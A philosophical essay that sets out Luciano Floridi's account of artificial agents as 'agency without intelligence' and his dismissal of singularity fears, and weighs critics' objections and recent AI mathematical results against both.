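# Luciano Floridi on Singularity Fears and AI as Agency Without Intelligence

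## Who is Luciano Floridi, and what does he mean by an artificial agent?

Luciano Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, is a philosopher of information and of the ethics of digital technology. He thinks artificial intelligence is a new and consequential kind of agent, able to act on the world, learn from the results and do harm, but that it has no intelligence at all. He considers the fear of a "singularity", a point at which machines design ever better machines and surpass human intelligence, implausible and a distraction from harms that are already here. He can call AI an agent without calling it intelligent because he uses "agent" in a minimal technical sense, which he worked out two decades ago, well before large language models.

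Floridi earned his doctorate at Warwick in 1990 and joined Oxford's philosophy faculty the same year. There he developed what he calls the philosophy of information, which treats information as a subject with its own metaphysics, logic, theory of knowledge and ethics. He held a research chair in that field at the University of Hertfordshire from 2008 to 2013, then returned to Oxford as a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2023 he moved to Yale as founding director of its Digital Ethics Center. He is also a professor at the University of Bologna, where he directs a second center for digital ethics.

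### Levels of abstraction

For Floridi, whether something counts as an agent depends on how one chooses to describe it. He calls this choice a level of abstraction, which he defines as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, together with a statement of which feature of the thing it stands for. For example, an owner, a mechanic and an insurer discussing the same car produce three different models of it, none of them mistaken. The owner tracks where it is parked and who had it before, the mechanic tracks the engine and the paint, and the insurer tracks running costs and market value.

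Floridi took the idea from computer science and, with his Oxford colleague J. W. Sanders, applied it to agents. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, picture anything that changes as a system with states and with rules for passing from one state to the next. Such a system is an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
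- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that to an observer it seems to learn.

A rock meets none of these criteria, and a pendulum meets only the second. A program that screens résumés appears to meet all three. So does a company, which is why Floridi counts organizations as artificial agents too.

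The theory's worked example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes that plays tic-tac-toe. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, described it in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds colored beads that stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the picked bead from each box that was used. After a draw the operator puts back two beads of that color, and after a win four, so that over many games Menace stops losing.

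Whether Menace is an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to an opponent and choose moves unpredictably, but cannot see it learn. At that level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptive. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its results improve and infers that its rule for choosing moves is changing with experience. At that level Menace meets all three conditions. A third observer, who can open the boxes and read the operator's manual, sees that the rule was always "draw a bead from the right box" and that only the number of beads changed. At this level Menace does not adapt, so it is not an agent.

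One odd consequence is that if a company publishes the code of a learning program, the program stops being an agent for anyone who studies the code, although nothing inside the program has changed. Floridi accepts this, pointing out that most users of commercial software cannot see the code, so the level that hides it is the appropriate one for them. He denies that the choice of level is arbitrary, because people can rank levels by how informative they are and how well they fit the data. It also helps his case that the same reasoning applies to people, since if we described someone neuron by neuron, under fixed physical laws, their learning would be just another update of state.

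Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, read Floridi's levels of abstraction as a way of modeling systems that stays largely neutral on what those systems are. On their view, a description that fits a machine does not justify crediting the machine with experience. By the same reasoning, leaving understanding out of a description is not evidence that the machine lacks it, so Floridi needs a further argument for his claim that AI has no understanding.

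### Moral agents without minds

The 2004 paper was mainly about morality. Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they call an agent a moral agent if it is capable of such actions. In their thought experiment, a security camera films two agents, H and W, who look after hospital patients. Both record a patient's condition, act on it without waiting for orders and revise their procedures based on past treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a machine, but the footage doesn't show which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who counts one of them as a moral agent at this level must also count the other.

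A second test uses a threshold to separate morally good agents from evil ones. Let f be a function that takes the current values of all the observables and returns a number, and let T be a tolerance that people have agreed in advance. The agent is morally good if f never exceeds T, and evil if some action pushes f above it. For a smart heating controller in a hospital, f could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being they ought to have. For a spam filter, it could be the percentage of messages put in the wrong folder. The calculation is mechanical, and all the ethical judgment comes from the people who choose T.

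Floridi and Sanders can call a spam filter a moral agent because they use the term in a weak sense that requires accountability but not responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible, it must also have had the right intentional states, which means it intended what it did or at least knew. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible, since he tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog is likewise accountable for saving a life but not responsible, because to the dog the rescue is a game. The same is true of software. Nobody should scold it, but people can repair it, disconnect it from the network or delete it, much as antivirus programs already deal with infected files.

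Many philosophers reject this. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, disagrees with Floridi about the word "agent", which he reserves for intentional beings that perform acts. A tree grows leaves, but growing leaves is not an act in this sense. For Himma, a moral agent must also choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant and applying it correctly to clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all this requires consciousness, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

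Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, directly criticizes the 2004 paper. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. Véliz argues that such a creature could cause good and harm, as a hurricane can, but could not be a moral agent, because a being that has never felt pain does not understand what it is to inflict it. Her example is software that targets poor and desperate people with ads for worthless for-profit colleges. The software cannot wonder whether the work is wrong, and it cannot quit. She also rejects the split between accountability and responsibility, arguing that to identify someone as a moral agent is already to treat them as a proper target of praise or blame. In practice, she fears, the people who designed and commissioned a harmful system will use it to avoid blame.

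Floridi replies that nobody can inspect another being's mental states, even a human's, so it makes sense to settle who or what caused the harm before asking about intentions. Véliz points out that tornadoes also need no human help. This is an objection to using autonomy alone as the test, but tornadoes don't learn from experience, so they fail the test as a whole. The disagreement is also partly about the word "accountable". Véliz uses it to mean answerable to others, while Floridi and Sanders use it to mean being the source of an action, and neither side thinks a spam filter deserves blame.

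The practical worry, that this view lets designers avoid responsibility, is harder to answer. Floridi and Sanders count it as a benefit of their view that people can stop searching for a responsible individual every time something goes wrong. Floridi does hold the makers of artificial agents responsible for what they create, and he later worked on how to distribute responsibility among many people, but the 2004 paper still gives designers an easy excuse when their software hurts someone. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raised this problem early, asking whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

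More recent work gives him only partial support. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against Himma and Véliz that a being without any experience could in principle be a moral agent. But Semler's agent has to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and the matchboxes do none of that. Semler calls the 2004 account "highly revisionary" and says that views of this type still have to justify their broad definitions. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object that the theory reduces moral agency to function and then makes it depend on the level of abstraction one picks. They add that one can grant machines an important moral role without calling them moral agents. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Floridi's later claims about AI, which require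 machines to meet the three conditions for agency but not to be moral agents.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adopt those three conditions to classify current AI systems, including those built on large language models, because the conditions require no mental states. They add a fourth condition, that goals guide the system's behavior. Floridi and Sanders had considered goals and left them out. They reasoned that machines can clearly exhibit goal-directed behavior, so a condition about goals would not separate people from machines, and that leaving it out makes groups and institutions easier to analyze.

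### The infosphere and the fourth revolution

Floridi calls the environment in which artificial agents act the infosphere. Others coined the word, as Lanzieri (2025) notes in *Henri Bergson and philosophy as conceptual design*, but Floridi made it popular. In the modest sense, it means the whole environment of informational things, with their properties, processes and relations, offline as well as on the internet. In the ambitious sense, it is another word for reality, on the theory that whatever is real is informational. His account of AI requires only the modest sense.

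Floridi explains humanity's place in the infosphere by extending a series of blows to human self-regard that Sigmund Freud described in 1917. Copernicus had moved humanity from the center of the universe, Darwin had denied it a separate place among the animals, and Freud himself had shown that people are not transparent to themselves. In *Artificial intelligence's new frontier*, Floridi (2008) adds Alan Turing as a fourth name, and he developed the idea in a 2014 book, *The Fourth Revolution*. He argues that since Turing, humans are no longer at the center of information processing and have had to accept that they are "inforgs", informational organisms who share their environment with other agents, some of them engineered, that also process information on their own.

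Floridi does not mean by this that machines now think. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, says that engineered artifacts are often not so different from biological agents, but on the previous page he credits robot companions with "the intelligence of a toaster". The two remarks are consistent only if agency and intelligence are distinct. Humans have lost their monopoly on agency but, in his view, not on intelligence. The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin is a loose one, though, because they corrected mistakes about how things had always been, whereas the fourth revolution depends partly on machines that people have since built.

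### Enveloping

Floridi argues that machines can succeed at so much without understanding anything because of a process he calls enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. A dishwasher is a robot that comes with its envelope already built. A person at a sink notices the burnt corner of a pan, scrubs harder there and handles the wine glasses with care. A machine that worked the same way would need eyes, hands and some judgment. Engineers instead built a closed box in which racks hold the dishes still, jets of water can reach them and nothing breakable gets in the way. Inside that box, a pump, a heater and a timer are enough to clean the dishes. The process still depends on the understanding of the engineers who designed the box and of the person who knows not to put wooden spoons in it.

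Factories apply the same principle on a larger scale, with whole buildings laid out around their robots. Floridi claims that enveloping has since spread from factories into ordinary life. People adapt their gardens to robot lawnmowers and fill the world with the data and connections that software needs. In Lanzieri's account of Floridi's 2023 book on AI ethics, the method is to turn tasks that demand skill into tasks that demand computation. The rules of chess fix every possible move, so a computer can explore enormous numbers of them. Football has no such list of moves, and Floridi treats a team of androids winning the World Cup as science fiction.

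In 2011 Floridi applied the idea of enveloping to driverless vehicles. He wrote that if they were getting around with less trouble, it was because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because engineers had finally built a thinking machine. He offered no measurements, and the claim could be wrong in a given case, since better object-recognition software would also make driving smoother. Enveloping explains the dishwasher very well, but it is a weaker explanation for machines that cope with surroundings nobody has prepared for them, and how many of those exist is an empirical question.

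Floridi warns that enveloping may lead people to rearrange their homes, their cities and even their concepts to suit machines, because that is the best way, or the only way, to make the machines work. His remedy is to do the rearranging deliberately: "it is a sign of intelligence to make stupidity work for you." Others have turned the idea into a safety measure. *AI and the path to envelopment* proposes confining AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect to small physical or virtual environments, where they can do their job without hurting anyone. Drawing the boundary requires knowing a system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and limits. That list is short for a dishwasher, but even the functions of a general-purpose chatbot are hard to list, because people use it for purposes its makers never specified.

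## What is "agency without intelligence", and does the thesis hold?

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, set out to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Floridi thinks engineers have had great success at this without producing any intelligence, because a task can require understanding from a person and none from a machine. Laid out step by step, his argument is:

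1. A system is an agent if it interacts with its environment, changes state on its own and adapts.
2. Current AI systems do all this, and they complete tasks for which a human would need intelligence.
3. They do it by processing the form of their data, such as which words tend to follow which, and not its meaning.
4. Processing form alone, however well, is not understanding.

Floridi concludes that AI is agency without intelligence. In *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview with ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America, he describes a "divorce" between completing a task and the intelligence a person would need to do it. He says his phone plays chess far better than he does but has "the understanding of my grandmother's coffee pot."

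### From GPT-3 to a prize-winning book

Floridi first made the case about language models in *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020), in which he and Massimo Chiriatti put mathematical, semantic and ethical questions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. It solved x + 4 = 10 but failed at x + 40000 = 100000. It produced irrelevant text when they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, and racist remarks like those in the human writing it had learned from when they asked what it thought of Black people.

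Floridi (2023) named the thesis in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial about ChatGPT. He says that large language models (LLMs) do statistically what people do by grasping meaning. He asked ChatGPT for a 50-word summary of *The Divine Comedy*. The summary ran over the limit and called the poem an epic, which he disputes, but he thought it better than a mediocre student's. He also asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and ChatGPT missed that the answer is Laura. He cites other work in which LLMs invented references, got plain facts wrong, and failed at trivial inferences and simple arithmetic. He calls them brittle because their performance collapses all at once when they fail.

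Floridi only partly accepts the popular comparison of LLMs with parrots, because LLMs combine their sources in new ways. He also compares them with lazy students who take a little from each of a dozen references and hand in something coherent, without having understood much or added anything. The best analogy he knows comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, which mentions a trickster who stuffs his mouth with tow, a coarse fiber, and pulls out endless ribbon. He thinks LLMs likewise take in huge quantities of data and produce what looks to people like information.

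In the same editorial, Floridi contrasts this kind of agency with older ones. A sea wave affects the world but cannot learn to do so better. Animals can, and people once thought gods and spirits could too. ChatGPT improved on GPT-3 partly because OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behavior according to rewards. Floridi sees this as something new, because the system learns without intelligence. In a 2025 paper with the same main title, he argues that agency is "multiply realizable", meaning that animals, people and machines can all be agents in different ways, just as a sundial and a quartz watch tell the time by different means. He considers artificial agency a separate kind rather than a poor copy of human agency.

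Floridi's book *La differenza fondamentale* (2025) is about the difference between acting and understanding. The Spanish translation has a blunter title, *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026) ("This is not intelligence"). The book won the 2026 Strega Prize for international non-fiction. Zazoom's *Filosofia per un'IA davvero umana* (2026) announced the ceremony for November 18 in Rome.

### Is a language model an agent?

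Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, disputes the first half of the argument. She objects that LLMs do not produce meaningful texts by themselves, because someone has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and ask for corrections. She borrows the idea of collaborative agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. On her account, the user and the model together are the agent that produces the text, with the user in charge. Since the user understands the text, that agent has some intelligence.

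The best reply is that she concedes the main point when she agrees that the model itself generates text without understanding. A dishwasher also needs someone to load it and press the button, but it still washes the dishes without understanding anything. Human supervision has also decreased since 2023. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) discusses systems in which AI agents interact without a human in between. He bases his case on their autonomy and says explicitly that he is not claiming they are more intelligent than people.

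Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further than van Lier. They argue that agency emerges from social interactions rather than belonging to any individual, and that whether something counts as an agent can depend on the observer. Floridi could accept the second claim, given his levels of abstraction. They also suspect that companies may want the public to see models as agents, because this shifts blame from the company to an opaque network. Floridi told ISSNAF that his thesis has the opposite effect. A system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, so the people who designed, bought and deployed it must answer for it.

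A second objection is that LLMs are not autonomous agents. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) start from theories that tie the mind to a living body. On these theories, an autonomous agent produces and maintains itself through its own activity, generates its own norms or goals, and is the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros find that an LLM fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, and they describe ChatGPT as a library that talks.

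Floridi can reply that he never claimed this much. His condition of autonomy is much weaker than theirs, and he agrees that LLMs have no purposes of their own. His definition is still very broad, though less so than van Lier suggests. She objects that it makes an earthquake an agent, which is true of the loose definition that opens the 2004 paper, but an earthquake, like Véliz's tornadoes, fails the stricter test that follows. *From AI to Octopi and Back* has a better counterexample. An octopus's tentacles are interactive, autonomous and adaptive, yet only the whole octopus is an agent. Floridi would have to say that a tentacle is an agent at some level of abstraction, which is consistent but makes the word "agent" less informative.

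In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) draws finer distinctions than Floridi by giving each system a profile with five dimensions: how far it pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it plans for the long term and whether it acts for reasons. A chatbot that answers one question and a program that works on a software project for a day would get very different profiles, although both can meet Floridi's conditions.

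The breadth of the definition also makes the thesis less surprising. Menace, a matchbox machine from 1961, was already an agent without intelligence by the 2004 definition. Floridi largely accepts this. He told ISSNAF that machines have always worked mindlessly, but people now give them tasks that until recently needed a mind.

### Borrowed meaning

Floridi's most developed argument for the second half of the thesis concerns the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. The problem is to explain how symbols that a system handles by formal rules connect to the things they stand for. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face this problem, because every definition leads only to more symbols, never to a horse or a river. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*,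 argue that LLMs succeed by bypassing this problem rather than solving it.

They compare two routes from a question to an answer. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts, interprets them and arrives at a set of propositions about the world. On the LLM route, the person writes a prompt, the software breaks it into tokens (small chunks of text), the model produces more tokens, and the person reads them as propositions. People also have direct experience of the world, which the diagram shows as a separate arrow that the LLM route lacks. The people who wrote the training texts had seen snow and picked up cups, and others could ask them to justify what they wrote. On this view, a model trained on those texts learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that Paris is the capital of France.

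The comparison also gives them a definition of hallucination. Let h be the situation of the person asking, P_human(h) the propositions that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) the propositions that a reader finds in the model's output. The answer is sound if:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Anything in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, it added a proposition that the airline's documents did not support. A hallucination can be true under this definition. Users could get the payments company Klarna's support chatbot to write Python code, and Floridi and colleagues count even correct code as a failure because nothing in the company's support material backed it up.

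This explains well how a text-only model can be so useful without having seen anything. It also gives some support to van Lier. If writers supplied the meaning and readers supply the interpretation, the model succeeds by drawing on other people's intelligence. "Agency without intelligence of its own" would describe that more exactly than a "divorce" between agency and intelligence.

The argument is weaker against systems with cameras and limbs. Floridi and colleagues say that an image file is one more human-made representation, and that a robot processes sensor data where a person has experience. But when snow falls in front of a camera, the pixels change whether or not anyone understands snow. Human eyes also convert light into signals, so the argument needs some other difference between the person and the robot, and the main one they offer is experience itself. They admit that philosophers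 still dispute whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensing and acting could one day ground symbols.

### The certainty and scope conjecture

Floridi and his co-authors treat hallucination as part of how LLMs work, which engineers can manage but not remove. In June 2025 he had proposed a more general limit. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, starts from a contrast between older AI programs, which could prove their answers correct in narrow domains, and generative models, which handle almost anything but offer no proof. He conjectures that no system can have both advantages in full. For a system M that turns inputs I into outputs O, he defines:

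- Certainty: C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f_M(x) ≠ Spec(x)], where f_M(x) is the system's answer to input x, Spec(x) is the correct answer, and "sup" picks out the input with the highest chance of error.
- Scope: S(M) = K(I) + K(O), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can generate something.

Floridi conjectures that for every "sufficiently expressive" AI system, the product of certainty and scope, C(M) · S(M), cannot exceed a fixed constant k. A system whose scope exceeds k would therefore always have some chance of error, which no amount of training could eliminate. Floridi has no proof, but he points to related results, such as the impossibility of a general method for verifying arbitrary programs. He says that if he had to guess, the trade-off would turn out to be an empirical regularity. A single system with very broad competence and essentially perfect reliability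 would refute the conjecture.

The general idea is plausible, but the formula has problems. A footnote puts k below 1. Scope is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which comes in whole bits, so a system with perfect certainty would need a scope of zero. That would rule out perfect certainty even for Coq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, which Floridi uses as his example of a system with "ironclad assurance".

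Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of breadth. A very short program can generate every possible text of up to a million characters, while a random list of a thousand long numbers has no short description, so the list counts as having more scope than a chatbot's entire range of inputs. A program that correctly reports whether each number on such a list is even has perfect certainty, and a long enough list pushes the program's scope above any k. Floridi could say that this program is not "sufficiently expressive", but he gives no precise test for that. Floridi corrected errors that Alberto Messina found in an earlier version of the formula. Messina also suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon's measure of information. Floridi agreed that this would be better in practice, but left the idea for Messina to publish.

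Even a repaired conjecture would not help to show that AI lacks understanding. Certainty here depends on the worst case, so a system that always gets one question wrong scores zero, as would every human expert.

### The proofs of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, is an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but the determinant is easy to compute, and the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs come with versions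 for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In the same month, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

These results neither strengthen nor weaken the certainty and scope conjecture. Lean certifies a finished proof, but it does not guarantee that the model will solve the next problem. Pairing a wide-ranging generator with a narrow, reliable checker is close to the hybrid design that Floridi recommended in 2025.

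They do more to weaken the evidence from 2020 and 2023. A system that proves VP ≠ VNP does not struggle with simple arithmetic. Floridi half expected this, since he noted in the editorial that developers soon fix such errors and that ChatGPT's answer about Laura was already out of date. But the comparison with lazy students no longer works, because a student who settled a problem open for more than four decades would have added something.

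The proofs also reveal a problem with the definition of hallucination. If P_human(h) contains only what a careful reader could find in the existing literature, a correct proof of an open problem counts as a hallucination. If it contains everything an ideal reader could deduce from that literature, the proof does not, but the model has done much more than give people access to what they already knew. Experience of snow and coffee cups also explains little about mathematics, since no mathematician has ever seen or touched a permanent.

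Floridi has not changed his mind. In September, before the proofs came out, he told ISSNAF that AI systems do "advanced maths" without understanding anything. In *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), an interview Instituto Humanitas Unisinos published on December 3, he calls the change AI has brought "surprising" but still insists people should not call it intelligence.

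Floridi can reasonably reply that chess programs have beaten every human for years, yet few people credit them with understanding. Formal proof resembles chess in that the rules fix which steps are legal and a machine can check whether the goal has been reached. In Floridi's terms, mathematicians had already built the envelope. The comparison has limits, because a chess program only has to choose from a short list of legal moves, while finding a long proof usually requires deciding which intermediate results are worth proving.

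### What could count against the thesis?

Floridi told Public Seminar (2025) that a result reveals "nothing" about the process that produced it. A visitor who sees clean dishes, for example, cannot know whether Floridi or the dishwasher cleaned them. He also imagined a person and a machine on opposite sides of a transparent screen, assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *The School of Athens*. The person sees faces and sky, while the machine sees only blank pieces and finds out by trial and refinement which shapes fit.

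Floridi can reasonably count failure as evidence against understanding without counting success as evidence for it. Anyone who understood the question about Laura would answer it correctly, so a wrong answer is evidence against understanding, but a right answer could have been produced without it. This means, however, that Floridi loses evidence whenever a failure disappears, and he has lost most of the evidence he had in 2023.

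Critics can object that understanding comes in degrees and that people normally judge it by performance. A student who can apply a theorem, spot a flawed proof of it and explain the flaw understands more than one who can only recite it. Floridi used a similar test in the 2023 editorial, where he wrote that people really know a topic when they can correct and improve an encyclopedia article about it, and decide whether anyone should write the article at all. Current models can correct and improve articles. His recent work increasingly emphasizes the remaining part of the test, deciding what is worth writing, as the human contribution.

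Floridi and colleagues also describe evidence from inside the models. In a 2025 study, Wu and others gave language models and vision-language models tests that separated cues about a scene from ordinary text. A matching cue made the right word more predictable than word statistics alone would have. The researchers traced this effect to certain "attention heads", components that carry information from one part of the input to another. These heads collected the information about the scene and passed it to the point where the model predicts the next word. Disabling some of these heads made the predictions worse.

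This does not look much like a jigsaw of blank pieces, because information about the scene helps determine the word. Floridi and colleagues reply that the pixels are representations too, so the model has linked one set of representations to another and still has no contact with the world. Their reply would apply equally to any discovery about a model's internal workings, since whatever researchers find there will be a representation. They respond the same way to robots and to the theory that meaning consists in how internal states relate to one another.

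Only experience is left, and Floridi has held since 2004 that nobody can inspect another being's mental states. By his own standards, it is hard to name an observation that would count against his thesis. He and his co-authors appeal to Ockham's razor, arguing that nobody should credit a machine with understanding while statistical pattern-matching over human texts explains its behavior. That would make the thesis testable if he said in advance what pattern-matching could not achieve. If "pattern-matching" covers anything a computer might do, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, no result could count against the thesis.

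The thesis is therefore partly empirical and partly a matter of definition. The empirical claim is that machines now complete a great many tasks that used to require human understanding, and developments in 2026 have confirmed it beyond what most people expected. Whether they do so with no understanding at all depends on what one means by the word. Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* makes a similar point about whether solving problems amounts to intelligence. Floridi might not mind this dependence on definitions, since a talk summary from Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, has him suggesting that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agent it is. That is sensible advice, but anyone who takes it also gives up his 2023 inference that machines are brittle because they lack understanding. Whether a lack of understanding makes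 AI any less dangerous is a separate question.

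## Why does Floridi dismiss fears of superintelligence, and are his arguments sound?

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

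Floridi has given much the same answer for over a decade. Floridi (2015), in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L.*, assigns people who take Good's scenario seriously to a "Church of Singularitarians" with three dogmas:

1. Superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. The current generation has a primary duty to prevent it or to make sure that it is benign.

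In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room in which some people panic about monsters when they could turn on the light and avoid the furniture. He makes the case at greater length in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), where he loosens the first dogma to "likely or at least not impossible". He accepts this weaker version himself, since he grants in the same essay that true AI, a machine with a mind like HAL's in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is logically possible. He objects to treating that possibility as a reason to worry.

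### Teapots and earthquakes

Floridi agrees that humanity would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but he argues that this is no reason to expect it. The trouble would be even deeper if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and that is no reason to expect them either. Saying that superintelligence "could" happen also gives no reason to expect it, if that only means the idea contains no contradiction. He borrows an example from Bertrand Russell, who pointed out that nobody can disprove the existence of a tiny china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, and that this is no reason to believe in one. People in Japan prepare for earthquakes because they have evidence about them, but Floridi thinks superintelligence is more like the possibility that you are the first immortal human.

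This refutes some bad arguments. A colleague once told Floridi that people should take the singularity seriously because they had been wrong to think flying impossible. Floridi replied that the same reasoning would justify taking immortality seriously.

But Good proposed a mechanism, which evidence can make more or less credible, rather than relying on bare possibility. Some of the world's richest companies also say they are trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit around the sun. Floridi answers that people with financial reasons to say something is possible are the last people to ask. That is a good reason to distrust the companies' promises, but not results that outsiders can check, such as the AI-written proofs of November 2026.

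Floridi also criticizes experts who say "not yet" when asked about true AI. He concedes that if a Terminator were merely a long way off, "we should panic. Immediately." His own answer is that, to the best of our knowledge, it will never happen. He therefore has to show more than that superintelligence is distant or doubtful. The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today* (2016), a bad-tempered reply to one of his essays, is at least right that something that has not happened yet can still happen.

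### Is there a route to true AI?

Floridi moves from "doubtful" to "never" by arguing that nothing in computer science leads toward true AI. He says current machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and adding zeros still gives zero. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) makes the same point by arguing that climbing a tree is not a step toward the moon, because the journey ends at the top of the tree. He later tentatively credited this image to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Floridi (2023) says in the magazine *Letras Libres* that language models are not a step toward science-fiction AI either.

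The argument from zeros proves too much, because it would also rule out human understanding. No single neuron understands English, yet a brain made of neurons does. Floridi can reply that nobody knows how brains do this, and he does say that people cannot engineer true AI when they understand so little about their own intelligence. In an interview with Vilaça and Karasinski (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, he adds that nature's success in producing brains doesn't mean people can do it too, since nature also produced the solar system and nobody expects engineers to build another one.

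Floridi's own account of AI undermines this reply, because it implies that a superintelligent machine need not work like a brain. On his view, AI succeeds at one task after another without copying human understanding, so not knowing how understanding works doesn't limit how many tasks machines can learn to do.

The tree is a better image, but only if AI's abilities have a low upper limit. Floridi suggested a limit in the 2016 essay, when he wrote that his robot vacuum cleaner would clean better and better but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card. The vacuum cleaner still can't, but other software can, and by September 2026 Floridi was listing holiday budgets among the things AI drafts without understanding them.

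### Turkeys and growth curves

Floridi next attacks the argument from exponential growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2045 AI would exceed people's ability to understand or control it. Floridi treats such scenarios as extrapolations from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He points out that transistors can only get so small, and that the law describes computing power, not intelligence. He also quotes a joke from *The Economist* about the average American turkey, which grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30 pounds in 2014. If that growth continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000.

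Growth often follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, instead:

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, r the rate of growth and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L · e^(r(t − m)). Floridi is therefore right that a period of exponential growth doesn't guarantee more of it. But we can also tell very little about how high L is from early data. AI may well level off, but Floridi gives no reason why it should do so below human ability, and chess programs kept improving past the level of the world champion.

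Good's argument doesn't depend on Moore's law. He was describing feedback, in which better machines improve the process that produces machines, whereas better turkeys don't improve turkey breeding. The feedback might still run out if each improvement were harder to find than the one before. That would be a serious argument against an intelligence explosion, but Floridi doesn't make it.

### Does superintelligence need a mind?

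Most of Floridi's confidence comes from his thesis that AI is agency without intelligence. He describes how AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to outplay everyone by playing against itself. He compares the program to a dishwasher and concludes that people can disregard any apocalyptic vision of AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the people he is answering define intelligence by performance. Good's definition refers to intellectual activities. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), counts machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Suppose a machine outperformed every human at science, business, persuasion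 and war, but understood none of it. Bostrom would call it superintelligent, even though Floridi would call it agency without intelligence. The machine could be just as dangerous even if Floridi's thesis were entirely true.

In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, Simeone (2022) compares Floridi and Bostrom as opponents and finds that debates about long-term AI are full of hidden assumptions. These surely include assumptions about what "intelligence" means.

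Floridi gives a better defense in the interview with Vilaça and Karasinski. If a fire breaks out during a game of chess, the human player leaves the building, while the program keeps playing until it burns. Floridi argues that a system this narrow will not take over the world. But his argument is about the range of a system's abilities, and it would work equally well if the program understood chess perfectly. It also gets weaker as single models come to handle more kinds of tasks.

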